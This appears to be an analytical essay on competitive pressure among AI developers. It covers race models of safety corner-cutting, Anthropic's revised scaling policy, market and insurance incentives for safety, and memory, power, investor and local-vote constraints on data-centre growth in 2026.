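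If two teams with *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1 both start at complete safety, either can raise its chance of winning by one percentage point by lowering its safety by 0.01. That gain is worth about 0.01. The cut also adds a one-point risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, a loss of about 0.005. Because the gain is larger, both teams keep cutting until their safety reaches 0.5, where the gain from a further 0.01 cut has also fallen to 0.005. The chance of disaster is then 50 percent, although each team is no more likely to win than if both had stayed completely safe.

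The next table applies the paper's formulas to other cases, keeping *μ* at 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster if nobody knows any team's ability | If each team knows only its own | If every team knows everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity always makes disaster more likely. Adding teams usually does too, except when ability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own ability. With *μ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, for example, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 percent. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

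Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams can take more risks when they know more about their own and their rivals' capabilities. A team has reason to gamble if it knows it is weak, and a leader has reason to hurry if it knows a rival is close behind. In their model, if everyone knows the leader is ahead by 0.3 and *e* is 1, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.3. AI labs publish test scores with most releases, so they know roughly how capable their rivals' released models are. Secrecy might reduce the pressure to hurry, but Armstrong and colleagues note that it also makes trust and agreements harder.

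### If the teams misjudge the danger, or make a deal

The teams in this model know exactly how dangerous it is to skimp on safety, whereas AI developers don't know this and disagree about it. Suppose the two teams with *e* = 1 that know nothing about anyone's ability both believe that skimping is half as dangerous as it is. Neither would then take any precautions, and the chance of disaster would rise from 50 percent to 100 percent. Modest optimism can increase the risk this much because each team's optimism also puts pressure on the other to skimp.

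The teams also can't make a binding agreement. If those two teams agreed on complete safety, each would expect a result worth 0.50 on average, twice the 0.25 it expects from racing. But a team that secretly lowered its safety to 0.82 could expect 0.54, while the honest team would get 0.33. Both teams therefore gain a lot from an agreement, but each has a small incentive to cheat, so the agreement needs a way to detect cheating.

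Antitrust law may stop companies from agreeing among themselves to release models later, but companies in one country can ask their government to enforce the same rules on all of them. Governments have no authority above them to do this, and enmity between them can be higher, as the American policies aimed at beating China suggest. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust between nations, sharing discoveries and merging rival projects, all of which would lower *e* or *n*.

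### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic once promised to slow down even if nobody else did. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, set out the safeguards the company would need at each level of AI capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

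On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced its *Responsible Scaling Policy* with a version that no longer promises to pause alone (Anthropic, 2026). The new version includes recommendations for the whole industry, along with risk reports and rules for outside review. The company argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Firstpost reported that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

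Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded no lab's safety commitments were worth anything.

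The criticism grew in November, when a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web (2026), in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, reported that the signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and that the organisers cited the dropped promise. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

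Anthropic's main defence against this charge is the argument it gave in February. OpenAI has responded differently. When the person who had led the writing of its safety reports quit and called its culture "broken", the company replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports (2026). If that is true, a single company can slow down at least a little.

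Whether Anthropic's argument holds depends on how its rivals would react to a pause. Suppose it has one rival whose safety level is 0.2 whatever anyone else does, and both draw their abilities from the same range, with *μ* = 1. If Anthropic insists on complete safety, it wins only 2 percent of the time, and the overall risk of disaster is 78 percent. If it lowers its safety to 0.53, it wins 22 percent of the time and the risk falls to 73 percent. A careful company can therefore slightly reduce the overall risk by accepting less than complete safety.

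In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams are careless only because they are racing. If one of three equally matched teams drops out, the other two have less reason to hurry, and the risk falls from 67 to 50 percent (with *μ* = 1, *e* = 1 and no information about ability). Anthropic's argument therefore holds only if other developers would be careless even with less competition. That may be true of some of them, but Anthropic's presence could also be one reason they hurry.

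### A forced race or a chosen one?

A company that says competition forces it to race may be right, may want to race anyway, or may be acting against its own interests. The table gives invented payoffs to the company in each case, with higher numbers better.

| | Both slow down | Only the rival races | Only this company races | Both race |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forced race | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
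| Chosen race | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Self-defeating race | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

In a forced race, the company does better by racing no matter what its rival does, but it would accept a limit on both companies. In a chosen race, it would turn down such a limit because it prefers racing to a joint slowdown. In a self-defeating race, the company should slow down even without an agreement.

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people too readily assume they are in an arms race. If AI is likely to kill everyone, it is likely to kill whoever builds it, so not building it can be in a developer's own interest. She pointed out that people around the world eat almost no sand, without needing a treaty, because hardly anyone benefits from eating it and people know that. On this view, persuading developers of the danger could achieve much of what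 would otherwise require an agreement.

Her argument is strongest if slowing down lowers a company's own risk. A company that expects a rival to cause the same disaster a few months later gains only those months by slowing down. The argument is also weaker for a company that thinks disaster is unlikely and the prize enormous.

Companies' behavior can help tell these cases apart. A company in a forced race should support strict rules that bind it as well as its rivals, slow down when it has a comfortable lead, and avoid making a slowdown more expensive for itself. Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry fit a forced race. Its compute commitments don't fit as well, since it would owe most of that money even if its rivals stopped. Competition may have pushed it into signing those contracts, but they now give it a reason to keep growing even without competition.

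### When customers pay for safety

Competition can also make AI safer, because businesses don't want to buy a model that embarrasses them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) considers one company that supplies a model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency pays for the mistake. Each agency can reduce such mistakes by collecting more data for safety training.

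An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more and take business from the others. This gives it an extra reason to invest in safety, and the agencies generally invest more than would maximise the industry's profit. With five agencies whose services are moderately good substitutes (*γ* = 0.5 in Tsoy's notation) and accident costs that halve when safety data doubles, each agency's model gets about 53 percent more safety data than it would if the agencies maximised their joint profit.

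Adding competitors doesn't always make products safer, though. Each of those five agencies still uses about 17 percent less safety data than it would if there were only two, because it sells less and has less to gain from lower costs. But if the supplier invests enough by itself, more customers can raise the total, since its work benefits all of them.

The supplier may still invest too little in safety. Tsoy assumes that it doesn't pay for accidents, so it gains from safety only through the fees it charges. Each customer negotiates separately, and the supplier gets only part of the value it creates. Suppose it gets half of that value through fixed subscription fees, and its safety data is only partly useful for each customer's work (*ρ* = 0.5). It would then collect a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry, as long as customers are also investing. Together, the customers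 would pay for more, but none has a reason to pay for the others' benefit. Charging by the token, as labs often do, weakens the supplier's incentive further.

Tsoy's model has only one supplier, so it can't show what happens when several labs race one another. It also leaves out catastrophic risks and deals with smaller, more frequent errors that extra training data can reduce.

### Why companies may neglect rare catastrophes

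Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, expects competition to fix the faults that customers notice. A model that makes things up loses sales, so a lab that solves the problem gains an advantage. A lab has much less reason to prevent a disaster that may never happen and would mostly hurt people who aren't customers.

Suppose a lab with revenue of $68 billion a year is considering two projects, each costing $100 million. One fixes a common error and raises revenue by 1 percent, or $680 million. The other halves a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of a disaster that would cost $1 trillion, so it saves society $500 million a year on average. If the lab could pay at most $250 billion in damages, its own expected saving would be only $125 million a year. Both projects are worth doing, but a lab with too few researchers to do both would choose the first.

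Limited ability to pay isn't the main problem, in Trout's view. In 2025 he thought a sudden $20 billion liability could bankrupt several AI start-ups, but not the large technology companies. Anthropic, then one of the start-ups at risk, has since raised enough money to survive a loss of that size. Trout puts more weight on other causes:

- Safety research often costs the same however much a company sells, and rivals can copy the results.
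- A start-up that is losing money may worry more about falling behind this year than about an unlikely disaster.
- One company's accident can damage the whole industry's reputation, so each company bears only part of the harm from its own carelessness.

His direct evidence is weaker than his reasoning. He cites reports of hurried safety tests, OpenAI's decision to disband its team for controlling future superhuman AI, and a survey in which 70 percent of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to get more priority. These suggest that labs do too little about safety, but they don't show that competition is the cause.

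Insurance might help because an insurer that covers several labs doesn't care which one wins. It wants fewer claims, so it could refuse to cover a careless lab, charge it more, or pay for research that benefits them all. Trout doubts this would happen without a law requiring labs to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a specialised insurer that the labs own together.

American nuclear power companies built something similar after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, when they realised that one operator's mistake could ruin them all. They set up an institute to inspect one another's plants and an insurer that covers only its members. But the plants had insurance before the accident too, and it didn't prevent it. Insurers of AI labs would also have to price a kind of disaster that has never happened.

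## What could weaken the push to build more capable AI?

In November 2026, memory makers were short of chips to sell, investors sold AI shares, and voters in dozens of American towns turned against data centres. Competition may push labs to speed up, but they still need parts, electricity, outside funding and sites for data centres. Bengio and colleagues think data or energy bottlenecks could plausibly slow AI progress before 2030, though they consider steady or faster progress plausible too.

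### Memory and packaging

A modern AI chip combines a logic chip, which does the calculations, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A process called advanced packaging joins them on a thin layer of silicon. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12 percent of the most advanced logic chips. They could get more logic chips by outbidding phone makers, but they couldn't get more packaging or HBM that way because they were already buying nearly all of it.

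Packaging was the first bottleneck and the quickest to ease. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC could package about 14,500 wafers (the discs that chips are cut from) a month at the end of 2023, 37,500 at the end of 2024 and 70,000 at the end of 2025. Memory then became the main constraint, and Epoch AI expects it to remain a constraint through 2027 (*Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, 2026). Memory makers expand cautiously because they have lost a lot of money in past gluts, and a new factory usually takes two to three years to build and equip. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, one of the three main suppliers.

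HBM is a stacked form of DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones, so a shortage of one affects the other. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that DRAM makers' revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369 percent higher than a year earlier, although they shipped only about 4 percent more memory. If both figures cover the same twelve months, the average price rose to about 4.5 times its earlier level.

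A price rise this large is to be expected when sellers can't produce more and buyers can't easily do without. Suppose buyers want twice as much memory as before at any given price, supply is fixed, and the price elasticity of demand is −0.5. The price then has to rise fourfold before buyers cut their purchases enough to match supply. Many of the buyers who cut back in 2026 were makers of phones and PCs, and shipments of those devices fell by about 20 percent.

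In August, Samsung warned that the memory shortage could last until 2028, according to Amir (2026), in *Samsung warns RAM-pocalypse could last until 2028*. AI companies and cloud providers have signed three- to five-year supply deals, which cover up to 70 percent of the big memory makers' capacity, according to Han (2026), in *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals*. These deals make building factories less risky, but they leave less memory for everyone else in the meantime.

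The memory shortage limits AI mainly by limiting how many chips Nvidia can make, not by making them unaffordable. Epoch AI estimates that memory made up 63 percent of the component cost of AI chips at the end of 2025. Nvidia's production costs are only about a quarter of its revenue, so memory accounts for at most 16 percent of what its customers pay. If the price of memory doubled and Nvidia passed on only the increase, its chips would cost at most 16 percent more.

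### Electricity

Some companies have been short of electricity, even while a shortage of memory held back chip production. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that he had chips he couldn't plug in because he lacked buildings with power. In January 2026, Epoch AI put the power capacity of the world's AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts, roughly the peak use of New York State. Builders can finish a data centre in a year or two, but a large gas turbine can take five years or more to arrive, and a new long-distance power line often takes ten.

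Hyperscalers can afford to pay very high prices for power because electricity is a small part of the cost of an AI data centre. Suppose a one-gigawatt data centre costs $40 billion, or about $10 billion a year over five years with interest. Running it all the time at $80 per megawatt-hour would add about $700 million a year for electricity. Doubling the electricity price would raise the total annual cost by less than 7 percent.

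A power shortage that hardly deters the builders of data centres can still turn neighbouring households against them by raising electricity costs. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states, pays power stations to be available at times of peak demand. The price in its auctions rose from about $29 per megawatt per day for the year beginning in mid-2024 to $270 for the next year and $329 for the one after. The grid's independent monitor blamed data centres for most of the first jump. At $329, the charge for a one-gigawatt data centre comes to about $120 million a year. Its owner will barely notice that, but other customers pay the higher price too.

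### What investors thought in late 2026

In Bank of America's monthly survey of fund managers, a record net 38 percent said that companies were overinvesting in AI, according to *Investor skepticism won't end the AI era. It will fix it* (Stringham, 2026). The net figure is the share who thought companies were investing too much minus the share who thought they were investing too little. Eastmoney's *美银全球基金经理调查：科技股净超配比例现2006年以来最大降幅* (2026) reports that 169 managers, who together manage $461 billion, took part from November 6 to 12.

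*Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026) reports that about 52 percent of fund managers expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a cut in capital spending within six months, and only 16 percent wanted companies to invest more. The share naming an AI bubble as the biggest risk to the world economy rose from 23 to 34 percent in a month (Kommersant's *Bank of America* (2026)). But these managers weren't preparing for a crash, since they held very little cash and only 3 percent predicted a recession. Those with a larger than usual share of their portfolio in technology stocks also still outnumbered those with a smaller one.

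The Nasdaq share index had already fallen from a gain of as much as 18.7 percent for the year in October to a loss of more than 2 percent by November 20, according to Institutional Investor's *The AI Trade Has Lost Its Mania*. Several data-centre companies delayed or cancelled share sales, and even Meta had to pay more to borrow. By early December, OpenAI had cut its target valuation.

### Can one year's spending pay for itself?

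The four largest hyperscalers plan to spend about $730 billion in 2026. The yearly revenue they need to recover that is

revenue = capex × *r* / [1 − (1 + *r*)^(−*n*)] ÷ *m*

where *r* is the interest rate or return that investors require, *n* is how many years the equipment lasts and *m* is the margin, the share of revenue left after electricity, staff and other running costs. With 8 percent interest, a five-year life and a 60 percent margin, they need about $305 billion a year for five years. The table changes one assumption at a time.

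| Assumption | Unfavourable case | Revenue needed per year | Favourable case | Revenue needed per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Life of the equipment | 3 years | $472 billion | 8 years | $212 billion |
| Margin | 40% | $457 billion | 80% | $229 billion |
| Interest | 12% | $338 billion | 5% | $281 billion |

The revenue needed here depends most on how long the equipment lasts, closely followed by the margin, and much less on the interest rate. Ma (2026), in *How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?*, quotes the strategist Dan Greenhaus, who had the heavily indebted cloud firm CoreWeave in mind when he wondered whether another quarter or half a percentage point might be the breaking point. Half a point would add only about 1 percent to the revenue needed, but it could still ruin a company that, like CoreWeave, has to replace old loans every year.

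OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter, or $108 billion a year at that pace. This is about a third of $305 billion, and some of that revenue has to pay for equipment from earlier years. The gap is smaller than it looks, though, because hyperscalers also earn money from AI in other ways, such as better advertising, and not all of their capital spending is for AI.

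But the cost grows each year. If the companies kept spending $730 billion a year, by the fifth year they would be paying for five years of equipment at once and would need $1.5 trillion in revenue. The research firm Gartner reached a similar figure for all owners of AI data centres. According to Ma, Gartner estimates that these owners need $8.5 trillion through 2030 to cover their spending, financing costs and a 12 percent return, which averages $1.7 trillion a year if the count starts in 2026.

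### The case for continuing

Optimists point out that demand still exceeds supply. Paul O'Brien, a trustee of Wyoming's state pension fund, told Institutional Investor that there was no bubble yet, citing "rising rental prices for even old GPU chips". This is good evidence because it concerns the most important assumption in the calculation, which is how long a chip stays useful. If customers will pay more to rent an old chip than they did last year, the assumed five years may be too short.

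Revenue has also grown quickly enough to make the sums plausible. If the two labs' combined revenue tripled in a year, it would pass $305 billion. Anthropic's revenue grew much faster than that until the middle of 2026, but its growth slowed in the third quarter.

Old chips are valuable partly because new ones are scarce, which weakens this argument. If memory makers caught up while demand grew more slowly than expected, data centres would switch off their oldest chips first, since those use the most electricity per calculation. Equipment life, margins and revenue would then fall together. The investment manager Brad Conger thought that "heroic assumptions" about revenue had always been necessary, and that investors had simply noticed this.

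### Votes against data centres

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and 40 of them went against the industry. Montminy (2026), in *Data Centers on the Ballot*, sorted all 50 such measures scheduled for 2026:

- 24 were bans or temporary pauses, many of them for sites using more than 25 megawatts.
- 10 only asked for residents' opinion and had no legal force.
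- 9 concerned one particular project.
- 7 set rules for approval or zoning, such as requiring a public vote on large projects.

A developer blocked by a binding vote in one town can still go to the next county, and none of the measures covered a whole state. Local votes can still affect very large sites, though. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that residents of Piqua, Ohio, where Meta plans a data centre of up to 1.4 gigawatts, removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported it. Local politicians elsewhere will probably keep this in mind when deciding whether to support similar projects.

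States could do much more. The incoming governors of Texas, Georgia and Maine have all called for a pause on new data centres (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). The outgoing Texas governor had already ordered a halt to permits in September. Stanciuc cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45 percent of planned American capacity.

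Suppose companies plan to add 20 gigawatts of capacity in a year, 9 of them (45 percent) in restrictive states. The country would lose less than 45 percent, because some of that capacity already has permits and some can move. If 3 gigawatts have permits and another 3 move elsewhere, the loss is 3 gigawatts, or 15 percent. The projects that move may still start a year or more late, since they need a new site and a new grid connection.

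It's hard to tell whether local opposition is already slowing data center construction overall. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counted 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed in the first quarter. *Data Center Restrictions Make the Ballot in Dozens of US Cities* (Thornton, 2026) reports that Data Center Watch counted at least 45 projects, worth $68 billion, in the second quarter. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) puts the planned investment halted in the third quarter at $64 billion. These sums cover several years of spending and mix delays with cancellations, so they can't simply be subtracted from capital spending.

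Opposition seems to be growing. Thornton cites Quinnipiac polls in which the share of voters who would oppose a data centre in their community rose from 65 percent in March to 72 percent in September. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, Mahoney (2026) cites a Florida organizer who said voters kept bringing up data centres and utility bills. Developers could address complaints about bills by paying for their own power stations and grid connections, which they can afford. Objections to noise, water use or AI itself would be harder to resolve with money.

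### What railways and telecoms left behind

British investors put well over £100 million into railways in the second half of the 1840s. In 1847 alone they spent about £44 million, around 7 percent of national income. By comparison, $730 billion is a little over 2 percent of the American economy, and some of it goes abroad. Railway shares lost about two thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850, and companies never built about a third of the lines that Parliament had authorised. But the lines they did build stayed in use, and railways carried more than four times as many passengers in 1870 as in 1850.

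American telecom companies invested more than $500 billion, much of it borrowed, in the five years after a 1996 law opened their markets to competition. By 2002 the industry had lost about $2 trillion in stock-market value, and most of the new long-distance optical fibre carried no traffic. Global Crossing, which had listed $22 billion of assets when it went bankrupt, sold a 61.5 percent stake for $250 million. Its cables still worked, and over the following years online video and cloud computing filled much of the industry's spare capacity.

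In both cases the investors lost their money, but the network remained for others to use. A crash can even make the assets more useful, because the new owners don't have to earn back the original cost. Suppose our $40 billion data centre costs $1 billion a year to run. Its first owner needs about $11 billion a year to break even. Someone who bought it for $4 billion in a bankruptcy sale would need only $2 billion a year, and could rent out its chips for less than a fifth of the old price. A lab that survived the crash might then be able to afford more computing power than before.

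AI chips lose their value much faster than rails or fibre, though, and one left idle for five years would be nearly worthless. Fibre was still good after five years unused, and better equipment at each end let it carry more data than its builders had planned. Buildings, grid connections and memory factories would last much longer than chips, but chips and servers make up most of the cost of an AI data centre. Trained models and research methods would survive too, at least where someone had published them or could afford to keep running them.

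### If the money stopped

Suppose that in early 2027 lenders and investors refused to put any more money into AI. Small cloud companies would probably stop building first, since they depend on loans. Labs would then drop whatever they could cancel, such as Anthropic's agreement to buy computing from SpaceXAI. Next they would cut hiring, free use of their products and large experiments. They would keep serving paying customers for as long as possible, because that brings in money.

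Hyperscalers could continue without outside money, but at a slower pace. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent about $45 billion more than came in. If those three had spent only what came in, the four companies' combined capex would have been roughly $165 billion instead of $210 billion, still about 45 percent more than a year earlier. This slightly overstates what they could spend without outside money, because some of their cloud revenue comes from labs that are spending investors' money. They might also choose to cut much further if shareholders rewarded them for it.

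Even if nobody bought another chip, the existing ones would allow a lot of progress. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. If it used a million of them for 100 days at 40 percent of their top speed, it could do about 3.5 × 10²⁷ operations, more than 150 times what training GPT-4 is thought to have needed. Much of the computing power would also last several years because the chips would be fairly new. If purchases had been growing 2.5-fold a year before they stopped and chips lasted exactly five years, 85 percent of the computing power would remain after three years, 61 percent after four and none after five. Labs could also keep improving their algorithms, though probably more slowly without additional computing power for experiments.

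AI companies could survive a pause in funding for a while, even if AI progress slowed a lot. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a lab that stopped releasing models would lose customers much more slowly if its rivals stopped too. Anthropic's operating loss in the first half of 2026 was only about 7 percent of its research budget, so a modest cut to research would make it profitable.

Governments could replace some of the private money. Covering the hyperscalers' $45 billion quarterly shortfall would cost $180 billion a year, about three times the Pentagon's full AI request, most of which Congress hasn't provided. A rich country could pay that much if its leaders were frightened enough. At the peak of the Apollo programme, NASA spent about 0.75 percent of American national income, and the same share today would be more than $200 billion a year.

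Supporting a single frontier lab would be much cheaper. In early 2026, Anthropic was spending on research at a rate of about $19 billion a year. A government could take over data centres that bankrupt companies no longer wanted, or build new ones on military bases, where local zoning votes generally don't apply. Its programme would probably focus more on cryptography, hacking and weapons than on commercial uses such as checking insurance claims, and it might keep its best models secret.
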